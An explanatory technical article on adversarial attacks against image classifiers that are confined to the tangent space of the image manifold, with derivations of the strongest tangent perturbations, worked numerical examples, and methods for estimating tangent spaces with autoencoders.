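# Adversarial perturbations restricted to the tangent space of the image manifold

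## Image manifolds, tangent spaces and adversarial examples

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one, that makes a classifier err. The best-known cases come from image recognition. For example, a neural network may correctly label a photograph of a cat, then label it a truck after someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Most such attacks can alter any pixel, provided the total change stays small. A tangent-constrained attack must also move the image only in directions in which real images vary, such as the slant of a handwritten digit or the position of an object in the frame. It takes these directions from a flat approximation to the set of real images around the starting image.

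Researchers have known about adversarial examples for more than a decade but have not eliminated them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision.

### Images as points, and the ordinary attack

Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a greyscale grid of 28 by 28 pixels. It can be written as a list of 784 brightness values, which makes it a point in a space with 784 axes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are usually represented by 150,528 values. The space of all possible lists of a given length is called pixel space, and nearly every point in it looks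 like television static.

A classifier takes an image x and returns a probability p(c | x) for each class c. Its loss measures how badly it does on the correct label y, most often as

L(x, y) = −ln p(y | x).

The loss is about 0.01 when the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x to raise the loss. The gradient g of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. For a small perturbation δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly L(x, y) + g·δ, so the attacker can use g to choose a δ that raises the loss.

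The attacker must also keep the size of the perturbation δ within a limit ε. The l2 norm measures size as the Euclidean length of δ. The l-infinity norm measures it as the largest change to any single value, so every value may change by up to ε at once. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an l-infinity size of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. Changing all 3,072 values by this much gives an l2 length of about 1.7, so ε is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

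The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. One step of the l-infinity version reads

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(g(t)) ),

where g(t) is the gradient at the current image x(t), α is the step size and Π pulls the result back to the nearest point inside the size limit around the original image. (The name says descent because the attack descends on the negative of the loss.) Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the limit is 8/255, about 0.031, and α is 2/255, about 0.008. If the gradient keeps its sign, four steps carry the pixel to 0.531. A fifth would take it to 0.539, and Π returns it to 0.531. The l2 version moves along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it grows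 longer than ε. Both versions also keep pixel values in their legal range.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a measured value is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where PGD failed.

### The manifold hypothesis

The PGD step uses no information about what images look like. An attacker can add some by assuming the manifold hypothesis, which holds that high-dimensional data often concentrate near low-dimensional manifolds (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026, *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*). A manifold is a smooth curved surface of any dimension. One of the paper's examples is dSprites, a set of computer-drawn images of a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but for a given shape, four numbers determine them all: scale, orientation, horizontal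 position and vertical position. The images of hearts therefore form a four-dimensional surface inside a 4,096-dimensional space.

Nobody has such a recipe for photographs, so the case for the hypothesis is less direct. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two observations in its favour. Small changes of brightness or contrast turn an image into another plausible image, so each image has close neighbours. Random pixels almost never make a picture, so real images fill very little of pixel space. The surface cannot be flat, because the average of two natural images would then also be a natural image. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) treats the set as curved because such averages are not natural images.

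The dimension of the surface is much less settled. From distances between neighbouring images, Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used a generative model and got far higher figures for MNIST, including 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. On artificial images with exactly 100 degrees of freedom, their method returned 98, while the neighbour-based one returned between 35 and 40. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, likewise found that neighbour-based estimators fall further below the truth as the true dimension grows. Pope and colleagues' estimates are therefore probably too low, although Stanczuk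 and colleagues report the largest value among the images of each digit, and a typical image may have a lower one. The dimension matters because an attacker with 150 permitted directions has many more perturbations to choose from than one with ten.

The manifold hypothesis is meaningful only if it limits how sharply the manifold bends and how closely it folds back on itself, as well as its dimension. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that some smooth closed two-dimensional surface can reproduce the distances within any finite dataset almost exactly, if the surface may be as contorted as necessary. Without limits on bending and folding, a flat approximation to the manifold would also be useless a short distance from the starting image.

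### Decoder, Jacobian and tangent space

The simplest curved manifold is a circle in the plane. A point of the plane has two coordinates, but a single angle z picks out a point on the circle of radius 1:

D(z) = (cos z, sin z).

The decoder D is a function that turns a short latent code (here one number) into a full data point (here two numbers). An image decoder turns perhaps ten numbers into 784. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) gives an intermediate example, in which a single angle determines a 64-by-64 image of a blurred bright spot at that angle on a ring. As the angle goes through a full turn, the spot moves around the ring and the image traces a closed curve in 4,096-dimensional pixel space.

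The Jacobian J of a decoder is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its latent code, with one column for each latent number. For the circle the only column is (−sin z, cos z). At z = 0 the point is (1, 0) and the column is (0, 1), which points straight up, along the circle. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the general relation for a small latent change v:

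D(z + v) ≈ D(z) + J v.

As v varies, the right-hand side traces out a flat approximation to the manifold. The vectors J v make up the tangent space, the set of directions in which one can move from the point and stay on the manifold to first order. For the circle at (1, 0), the tangent space consists of the vertical vectors, and the flat approximation is the vertical line through (1, 0). For the bright spot, the one tangent direction is itself an image, with positive values just ahead of the spot, negative values just behind it, and values close to zero everywhere else.

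The normal space consists of all directions perpendicular to the tangent space. On the circle at (1, 0), this is the horizontal direction. Brightening a pixel in a far corner of the spot image is very nearly a normal direction, because moving the spot never lights that corner. For images, the normal space has far more dimensions than the tangent space. If the MNIST manifold had ten dimensions, the normal space at each digit would have 774.

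Any perturbation splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part. The tangent projector P keeps the tangent part and removes the rest. When the columns of J are independent of one another,

P = J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ.

On the circle at (1, 0), P projects the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) to (0, 0.4), and the normal part is (0.3, 0). Since 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, 64 per cent of the perturbation's squared length is tangent. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ cancels the decoder's speed along the manifold. For example, the decoder (cos 2z, sin 2z) has J = (0, 2) at the same point but gives the same P. The tangent space depends only on the manifold, whereas distance in latent code also depends on the choice of decoder. An attacker confined to the tangent space follows the projected gradient Pg, while ordinary PGD uses all of g.

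### When a misclassified image is a mistake

The bowl at the bottom of a handwritten 5 is open on the left. Curling the end of the stroke up a little further gives a 5 in a slightly different hand, but continuing until the stroke closes the loop gives a 6. Someone could have written nearly every image along the way, so the path stays close to the manifold of handwritten digits. A classifier that labels the final image "6" is right, and it would be wrong to count that label as an error because the path started from a 5.

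Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use such a 5 and 6 to motivate their definition. Let p be the true distribution of images and labels, and f the classifier. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y is a perturbed version x̃ for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

In an adversarial example, the classifier errs while the true distribution still favours the original label over each alternative. The closed loop fails the second condition, as does their toy case in which one class always sits at 0 and the other always at ε. A push of size ε turns a member of the first class into a perfect member of the second, so a classifier that changes its label is correct, even though the push might appear to defeat any classifier.

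Nobody knows p for real images, so in practice the second condition needs a substitute. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) requires the attacker to keep the image on the manifold and, separately, to preserve its label. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each class, so that a search starting from a 5 covers only images the decoder for 5s can produce. When they used one decoder for all classes, some of the resulting images changed their true label, even after they reduced the maximum latent change from 0.3 to 0.1.

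Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that each class lies on its own manifold, with gaps between them. They suggest that turning a 2 into an 8 probably means passing through images that are neither. To support this, they trained one generative model per MNIST digit, using the same total compute as a single model for all ten, and got better samples. Splitting the images at random instead made the samples worse. If they are right, a continuous path along the true manifold that starts at a 5 could never reach another digit, so following it could not change the true label. A single decoder does not guarantee this, because it maps one connected latent space continuously into pixel space. Its outputs therefore form one connected set, which has to bridge the gaps between classes.

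### On the manifold, in the tangent space, near in pixels

A perturbed image can be required to lie on the curved manifold, to differ from the original by a vector in the tangent space, or to be near the original in pixel space. These three constraints are easy to confuse, but the circle shows how they differ. In this example, the original point is (1, 0), the tangent line is the vertical line through it, and "near" means within 0.2.

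| Perturbed point | On the circle | On the tangent line | Near the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0) | no | no | yes |
| (1, 0.1) | no, off by 0.005 | yes | yes |
| (1, 3) | no, off by 2.16 | yes | no |
| (cos 0.1, sin 0.1) | yes | no, off by 0.005 | yes |
| (−1, 0) | yes | no | no |

The circle and the line meet only at the starting point, so no nonzero perturbation satisfies both of the first two constraints exactly. The difference is small for short steps, since a tangent step of length s ends about s²/2 away from the circle. Because this distance grows with the step, a tangent-constrained attack usually has a pixel limit as well. Strictly, the attack's results fall outside the definition of Stutz and colleagues, since p(y | x̃) is undefined where the true distribution puts no images. They approximate on-manifold adversarial examples well only while the step is short compared with the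 manifold's radius of curvature.

Pixel distance is a poor guide to position on the manifold. A digit shifted two pixels sideways is still an ordinary digit, but some of its pixels go from black to white, a change of nearly 1 in the l-infinity norm. Faint speckle across the background is a tiny change in the same norm, yet handwritten digits don't have it.

### Why restrict an attack to tangent directions

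Restricting perturbations to the tangent space separates errors on images the classifier could receive in normal use, such as a slightly slanted 5, from errors on images that never occur in the data. In MNIST-style images, for example, some background pixels are always black, so an attack that brightens them produces an image of the second kind. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks mostly leave the manifold.

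Errors of this second kind can exist even in a classifier that seems perfect. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced images with points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell the spheres apart. Their attack ran PGD but rescaled the point to its original radius after every step, so it stayed on its sphere and its true label could not change. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but the attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in trials with fewer than 100 dimensions.

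Testing tangent and normal perturbations separately can miss adversarial examples that combine the two. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022) defines one risk for perturbed points that stay on the manifold and another for perturbations along the normal space. It bounds the ordinary adversarial risk by the sum of the classifier's plain error rate, these two risks and a fourth term. The fourth term covers points that are safe under both kinds of perturbation but have a neighbour on the manifold with an error in its normal direction. The paper shows that the bound can fail without this term, using an example in which all the data lie on a line segment and share one label. The classifier makes no errors on the segment, and its errors close to the segment lie only above a few very narrow strips. Very few data points therefore have an error directly above them within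 the allowed distance, but every point can reach one through a perturbation that is part tangent and part normal.

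## Deriving the strongest perturbation within the tangent space

Suppose the starting image x is the decoder's output for some latent code z, so that x = D(z). An attacker looking for the most damaging image the decoder can make nearby changes the code by a small amount η and tries to

maximise L(D(z + η), y).

Xiao and colleagues use this formulation to attack classifiers by running PGD on the latent code. The decoder and classifier are both deep networks, so no formula gives the best η. If the attacker replaces both with linear approximations, the problem has an exact solution, but it is reliable only for small steps.

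The decoder's approximation is D(z + η) ≈ D(z) + Jη, which makes the perturbation in pixel space r = Jη. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, use this as a definition: a perturbation r counts as on-manifold if some latent change η satisfies r = Jη. The loss changes by about g·r, where g is its gradient at x. Together these give

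L(D(z + η), y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·Jη.

The last term, the first-order gain, doubles when η doubles, so it has no maximum unless the attacker limits the size of the perturbation. The attacker can limit the length of r in pixel space or the length of η in latent space, and this choice changes which perturbation is strongest.

### A limit in pixel space

With an l2 limit on the pixels, the attacker maximises g·r over tangent vectors r of length at most ε. Split the gradient into its tangent part Pg and its normal part g − Pg. The normal part is perpendicular to every permitted r and contributes nothing, so

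g·r = (Pg)·r = ‖Pg‖ ‖r‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between r and Pg. This is largest when r points along Pg and uses the whole allowance:

r = ε Pg / ‖Pg‖, with P = J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ.

The gain is ε‖Pg‖, and the latent change that produces it is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, reached the same answer without a decoder. They began with perturbed images on the manifold within a small l2 distance of x, which let them approximate the manifold by its tangent plane. Their derivation uses only a basis for the tangent space, so it holds however the attacker obtained that basis. The formula fails only when Pg is zero, and then no tangent direction changes the loss to first order.

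### A limit in latent space

If the limit is ‖η‖ ≤ ε, it helps to regroup the gain as (Jᵀg)·η. The best η points along Jᵀg, and multiplying by J gives the change in the image:

η = ε Jᵀg / ‖Jᵀg‖, r = ε JJᵀg / ‖Jᵀg‖.

The gain is now ε‖Jᵀg‖. By the chain rule, Jᵀg is the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent code, so a gradient step on the code moves the image along JJᵀg. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, use this identity to explain a privacy attack that reconstructs typical training images from a classifier. They call JJᵀ an "unnormalized projector". JJᵀ always produces a tangent vector, but it equals P only if the columns of J are perpendicular unit vectors.

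Both results are cases of one formula. If the attacker limits ηᵀMη for some positive definite matrix M, the best η is proportional to M⁻¹Jᵀg. Setting M = JᵀJ measures length in pixels, and the image perturbation Jη is then proportional to Pg. Setting M to the identity matrix measures length in latent units, and Jη is then proportional to JJᵀg.

### What the singular values do

The singular value decomposition shows where the two directions differ. It writes J as USVᵀ. The columns u₁, …, u_k of U are perpendicular unit vectors in pixel space that span the tangent space, and the columns v₁, …, v_k of V are perpendicular unit vectors in latent space. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁, …, s_k. A latent step of length 1 along vᵢ moves the image a distance sᵢ along uᵢ. Substituting into the two solutions gives

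Pg = Σ (uᵢ·g) uᵢ

JJᵀg = Σ sᵢ² (uᵢ·g) uᵢ.

The latent-space solution therefore weights each tangent direction by its squared singular value. One factor of sᵢ appears because the loss changes sᵢ times as fast along vᵢ in latent space as along uᵢ in pixel space. The other appears because the resulting latent step moves the image sᵢ times as far.

If every singular value equals s, then JJᵀ = s²P and the two directions agree for every gradient. The singular values are all equal exactly when the columns of J are perpendicular and of equal length. Nothing forces most decoders to satisfy this condition. The localized GAN, a generative model that Yu and colleagues use as one of their decoders, satisfies it approximately because its training penalizes the difference between JᵀJ and the identity matrix.

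### A worked example

Suppose an image has three pixels and the decoder has two latent variables. The columns of J are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and g = (1, 1, 3). The tangent space consists of all vectors whose third entry is zero. The latent gradient is Jᵀg = (2, 1), and JᵀJ is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1.

For the pixel-space limit, (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg = (½, 1), and multiplying by J gives Pg = (1, 1, 0). For the latent-space limit, multiplying Jᵀg = (2, 1) by J gives JJᵀg = (4, 1, 0). The cosine of the angle between these two directions is 5/√34 ≈ 0.857, so they are about 31 degrees apart. The table gives the first-order gain of each direction for a step of length 1.

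| Direction | Gain, pixel length 1 | Gain, latent length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pg = (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| JJᵀg = (4, 1, 0) | 1.21 | 2.24 |
| g = (1, 1, 3), unconstrained | 3.32 | not available |

Each of the two solutions gives the larger gain under its own constraint. An unconstrained perturbation of the same length in pixel space gains more than twice as much as either, because most of this gradient points out of the tangent space.

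In pixel space, any tangent direction at an angle θ from Pg achieves a fraction cos θ of the best possible gain. Here JJᵀg loses about 14 per cent of that gain. The loss can be much greater with more latent numbers. Suppose a decoder has 16, the gradient has equal components along all 16 uᵢ, and one singular value is far larger than the rest. Then JJᵀg points almost exactly along a single uᵢ, about 75 degrees from Pg, and achieves a quarter of the best possible gain.

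### Choosing between the limits

The main argument for Pg is that, unlike JJᵀg, it depends only on the manifold's tangent space and not on which decoder describes the manifold. In the worked example, rescaling the first latent number so that a unit change moves the image by 1 instead of 2 would leave Pg unchanged but change JJᵀg to (1, 1, 0).

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, correct for this when they search for changes to a person's data that would alter a model's decision. They multiply the latent gradient by M⁻¹, where M is JᵀJ plus a second term that grows where the decoder is uncertain. Without that second term, the image would move along Pg. They tested the method on census records, using a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. After 100 uncorrected latent steps, a record's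 features had changed by an average total of 3.37, and the classifier's score for the desired outcome was 0.94. With the corrected steps, the total change was 1.44 and the score was 0.85. The uncertainty term may account for part of the smaller change, since it also discourages steps into regions with little data.

The pixel limit has a weakness of its own when some singular values are tiny. If the second column of J were (0, 0.001, 0), Pg would still be (1, 1, 0), but moving the image a distance of 1 in that direction would require changing the second latent number by about 707. The decoder's linear approximation is unlikely to hold that far, and a direction this faint may be a numerical artefact. The latent limit gives such directions almost no weight. A simple compromise is to set M = JᵀJ + λI for some small positive λ, which weights each tangent direction by sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ), a factor close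 to 1 for strong directions and close to 0 for very weak ones. Dropping the weakest uᵢ from U has a similar effect.

### Taking many steps

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image, and the loss of a deep network changes slope as the image moves. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, turn the pixel-space solution into a multi-step attack by adding a projection to l2 PGD. Starting from r = 0, each step does the following:

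1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image x + r.
2. Project it onto the tangent space to get Pg.
3. Normalise Pg to the chosen step size α.
4. Add the result to r.
5. Clip r to the limit ε and the pixels to their legal range, as in ordinary l2 PGD.

Projection has to come before normalisation. In the worked example, normalising first and then projecting would leave a step of only 0.43α, because the projection removes most of the gradient. The shrinkage can be far greater on real images. In *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) attacked a classifier of computer-rendered vehicles whose raw gradients had a length of around 0.001. Projection onto a two-dimensional tangent space made them several orders of magnitude shorter. Instead of normalising, they used a fixed multiplier, which had to be about 2.4 million to change the classifier's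 answer, though they point out that normalising would allow a much smaller value.

Shamir and colleagues also had to allow the tangent-constrained attack more steps and larger perturbations. For ordinary PGD, they allowed up to 50 steps and an l2 limit of 2 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet. For their separate tangent and normal attacks, they allowed up to 1,000 steps and l2 limits of 10, 3 and 5 for the same datasets, and made the tangent steps ten times as long as the normal ones. The attack stops at the first misclassified image, so many perturbations are shorter than these limits.

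The projection can be computed as U(Uᵀg), which requires storing U but not the full matrix P. For an ImageNet image, P has about 22.7 billion entries and would take about 90 gigabytes in standard precision. With the 3,584 latent numbers that Shamir and colleagues used for ImageNet, U has about 540 million entries and takes roughly 2 gigabytes.

Xiao and colleagues use an equivalent method for their eigenspace attack, which confines perturbations to leading principal components of a class's training images. They write the perturbation as r = Uw, where w is a short list of coordinates, and run ordinary l2 PGD on w. Because the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, w has the same length as r, and a gradient step on w moves the image along UUᵀg = Pg. The equivalence depends on this orthonormal basis, because running PGD on η with r = Jη would move the image along JJᵀg instead.

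Shrinking r keeps it in the tangent space, but clipping pixels to their legal range may not. Suppose the tangent direction brightens two pixels equally, and they start at 0.9 and 0.5. Adding 0.3 to each would give 1.2 and 0.8. Clipping reduces the first to 1, so the actual change is (0.1, 0.3), which no longer brightens them equally. MNIST is especially prone to this because much of each image is already completely black, and clipping cancels any darkening of those pixels. An attacker can monitor the error by computing ‖r − Pr‖ / ‖r‖ after each step.

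Repeated steps update the gradient but not J, so they account for the curvature of the loss but not that of the manifold. Mahler and colleagues account for both by returning the image to the manifold after each step and computing new tangent vectors there.

### Why l-infinity limits are awkward

Most published attacks use an l-infinity limit. Without a tangent constraint, the best linear step under that limit is ε·sign(g). *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) lists this step with its counterparts for other norms, including the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. The best l1 step changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient. Neither step normally lies in the tangent space.

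Taking the sign of each entry discards the entries' relative sizes, which a tangent vector depends on. For example, a tangent vector for a handwritten digit might have 50 entries of size 1 along the edges of the stroke and 734 entries of size 0.001 elsewhere. Taking signs makes all 784 entries the same size, and only about 7 per cent of the result's squared length lies along the original vector. Shamir and colleagues say that l-infinity perturbations resemble random noise for the same reason, because faint background entries become as large as those on the object.

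A small example shows how the obvious repairs fall short. The tangent space consists of all three-pixel changes whose third entry is the sum of the first two. The gradient is g = (3, 1, 0), and each pixel can change by at most 1. The projected gradient points along (5, −1, 4).

| Method | Perturbation | Tangent? | Within limit? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take signs of Pg | (1, −1, 1) | no | yes | 2 |
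| Take signs, project again | (1.33, −0.67, 0.67) | yes | no | 3.33 |
| Take signs, project, shrink | (1, −0.5, 0.5) | yes | yes | 2.5 |
| Shrink Pg to fit | (1, −0.2, 0.8) | yes | yes | 2.8 |
| Exact solution | (1, 0, 1) | yes | yes | 3 |

Shrinking Pg gives a valid perturbation here, but not the strongest one. To find the strongest, the attacker must maximise g·Jη while keeping every entry of Jη between −ε and ε. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle reliably. For an MNIST image with 16 latent numbers, it has 16 unknowns and 1,568 inequalities. For an ImageNet image with the latent size of Shamir and colleagues, it has 3,584 unknowns and 301,056 inequalities. A multi-step attack would have to solve a new linear program each time the gradient changed.

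PGD normally avoids such work because it returns to the permitted region by simple clipping. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that clipping to an l-infinity limit and then to the legal pixel range gives the nearest point that satisfies both. This holds because both constraints are boxes aligned with the pixel axes. For an l2 limit, the same two-stage procedure always finds a permitted point, but not always the nearest one.

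A tangent space usually runs at an angle to the pixel axes, so clipping can push an image out of it, and projecting back onto it can push pixels outside their allowed range. Even for a single hyperplane, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) treats projection onto the intersection of the hyperplane and the box of allowed pixel values as a separate minimisation problem. A 16-dimensional tangent space for MNIST is the intersection of 768 hyperplanes. A solution still exists, because the unperturbed image satisfies every constraint.

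One general-purpose method is Dykstra's algorithm, which *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies to a different pair of constraints. The algorithm projects a point onto one convex set, then the other, and repeats. Before projecting onto a set again, it restores what the last projection onto that set removed. With this correction, the sequence converges to the point in the overlap nearest the starting point. A subspace and a box are both convex and easy to project onto separately, so the method would work for a tangent-constrained attack, but it would add an inner loop to every PGD step. Xiao and colleagues note that the projection is itself an optimisation problem, and restrict their eigenspace attack to l2 limits.

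Another option is to relax the tangent constraint. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) keeps the usual sign step and clipping, but computes the loss on a cleaned-up copy of the perturbed image. The cleaning can be simple, such as resizing or reducing the number of brightness levels, or it can use a denoising network or a diffusion model. The gradient then tends to favour changes that survive the cleaning. The attack is meant to also fool models other than the one used to build it, and an approximate constraint may be enough for that. The method does not guarantee a tangent perturbation. Even if the cleaning step were an exact projection onto the tangent plane, it would only replace g with Pg before the sign step, and the first row of the table shows the result.

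### When the gradient is zero

Both closed forms need a nonzero gradient. Yu and colleagues had none, because they were training classifiers on data that mostly lacked labels. Without a label y there is no loss L(x, y) to raise. They instead measured how far a perturbation changes the classifier's own output:

F(r) = distance between p(· | x) and p(· | x + r).

This distance is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there vanishes. The first term that can distinguish one direction from another is quadratic:

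F(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F at r = 0. Substituting r = Jη and limiting the pixel length gives

maximise ½ ηᵀJᵀHJη, subject to ηᵀJᵀJη ≤ ε².

At the solution, the gradients of the objective and the constraint must be parallel, which means

JᵀHJη = λ JᵀJη

for some number λ. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. (An ordinary one would have η alone on the right.) Multiplying both sides by ηᵀ shows that a solution of full length produces a change of ½λε², so the attacker wants the largest λ. In pixel space, the same equation becomes PHr = λr with r in the tangent space. The best r is thus the direction in which the output changes most sharply among tangent directions. The quadratic approximation gives r and −r the same value, so it cannot tell the attacker whether to slant a digit left or right.

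The choice of limit can matter even more here than in the first-order case. With the same J as in the worked example and a diagonal H with entries 1, 3 and 10, JᵀHJ is diagonal with entries 4 and 3. Under the pixel limit, the eigenvalues are 4/4 = 1 and 3/1 = 3, so the best direction is (0, 1, 0). Under a latent limit, they are 4 and 3, so the best direction is (1, 0, 0), at right angles to the first. Without the tangent constraint, the best direction would be (0, 0, 1).

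### Solving the eigenvalue problem without large matrices

For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, so computing it for every training image would be far too slow. Yu and colleagues use power iteration, which needs only products of matrices with vectors. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling it turns the vector towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, provided the starting vector has some component in that direction. Each round has three stages:

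1. Compute v = JᵀHJη.
2. Solve JᵀJμ = v for μ.
3. Set η = μ / ‖μ‖.

In the first stage, F becomes a function of the latent change η through r(η) = D(z + η) − D(z). Differentiating F twice with respect to η gives JᵀHJ plus a term containing the decoder's curvature. That term is multiplied by the gradient of F with respect to r, which is zero at the starting point, so it disappears. Computing JᵀHJη takes two backward passes through the networks. The first gives the gradient of F with respect to η. The second gives the product by differentiating the dot product of that gradient with the current η, which is held fixed.

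The second stage applies the same trick to the squared distance K(η) = ‖D(z + η) − D(z)‖². Its matrix of second derivatives at η = 0 is 2JᵀJ, but the paper omits the factor of 2, which makes no difference because the third stage rescales η. Given the products JᵀJμ, the conjugate gradient method can solve the equation by improving a trial answer step by step. JᵀJ is only 128 by 128 for the decoder that Yu and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, but building it explicitly would require all 128 columns of J for every image. After the last round, the perturbation is r = εJη / ‖Jη‖.

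Yu and colleagues typically run a single round, which takes only a small, fixed number of extra passes but may give a rough answer. In the example with the diagonal H, starting from η = (1, 1) gives an initial direction of (2, 1, 0), about 63 degrees from the best one. One round brings it to (2, 3, 0), still 34 degrees away, and three rounds bring it to (2, 27, 0), about 4 degrees away. Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are closer together. Even so, the tangent perturbations Yu and colleagues show for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 concentrate along object edges.

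Power iteration is closely related to the multi-step attack. At a small nonzero r, the gradient of F is approximately Hr. If an attacker starts from a small random tangent vector, computes this gradient, projects it and normalises it, these steps amount to one round of power iteration on PHP. The random start is necessary because an attack that started at r = 0 would stay there.

Yu and colleagues also wanted the strongest perturbation in the normal space, which must satisfy Jᵀr = 0. They considered this condition too computationally demanding, so they used a penalty to push r towards being perpendicular to only the tangent perturbation they had already found. Their "normal" perturbations can therefore have components along other tangent directions. An exact version seems feasible with the same tools. One backward pass through the decoder gives Jᵀr, the conjugate gradient method then gives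 (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr, and multiplying by J gives the tangent component of r, which can then be subtracted from r.

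## Finding the tangent space with an autoencoder or diffusion model

The formulas for the strongest tangent perturbation require the Jacobian J or an orthonormal basis U, which an attacker has to estimate for handwritten digits and photographs. One approach is to train a network that produces such images, then measure how its output changes when its input changes slightly.

### Nudging each latent number

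An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a latent code z of k numbers, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x′ that should look like x. Shamir and colleagues estimate the tangent space for each test image as follows:

1. Encode x to get z, and decode z to get x′.
2. Add a small number h to one entry of z and decode the result.
3. Subtract x′ from the new image to get a difference image.
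4. Do the same for every other entry, which gives k difference images d₁, …, d_k.
5. Take the span of the difference images, meaning all their weighted sums, as the tangent space.

Dividing dᵢ by h gives an estimate of the i-th column of J, but does not change the span. The method takes k + 1 decoder passes per image. With the latent sizes that Shamir and colleagues chose, that is 17 passes for MNIST, 129 for CIFAR-10 and 3,585 for ImageNet.

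Computing the projector P takes one more step, because the difference images usually have unequal lengths and are not perpendicular. If A is the matrix with columns d₁, …, d_k, then AAᵀg points roughly along JJᵀg, the solution for a latent limit, rather than along Pg. A QR decomposition or a singular value decomposition of A gives an orthonormal basis U with the same span, and then P = UUᵀ. For example, if d₁ = (2, 0, 0) and d₂ = (1, 1, 0), scaling d₁ to length 1 gives (1, 0, 0), and removing from d₂ its part along d₁ leaves (0, 1, 0), so these two vectors form the basis. For an ImageNet image with 3,584 latent numbers, this step takes several trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

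The accuracy of the tangent depends on h. On the circle from the first section, moving the angle from 0 to 0.1 gives the difference (−0.005, 0.0998), which is about 3 degrees off the true tangent. Halving h halves this error, but a very small h loses precision because single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. If the nudge changes a pixel by 0.00001, the subtraction leaves about two reliable digits. Nudging in both directions and subtracting one result from the other is more accurate, but takes 2k passes. On the circle, it gives an exactly vertical vector.

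Automatic differentiation avoids the choice of h. Forward mode carries a latent direction v through the decoder along with z and returns Jv, exact up to rounding. Setting v to each latent axis in turn gives all of J in k passes, each taking perhaps two or three times the compute of an ordinary pass. Reverse mode, which is normally used to train networks, gives one row of J per pass, so it would need 784 passes for an MNIST image and 150,528 for an ImageNet image.

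*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* samples l codes along each latent axis, decodes them, and keeps the first principal component of the l images, which is the direction in which they vary most. If the samples lie evenly on both sides of z, much of the error from curvature cancels, as it does in the two-sided difference. This raises the number of decoder passes to k × l per image. With 128 latent numbers and, say, ten samples for each, that is 1,280 passes per image, or 64 million for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

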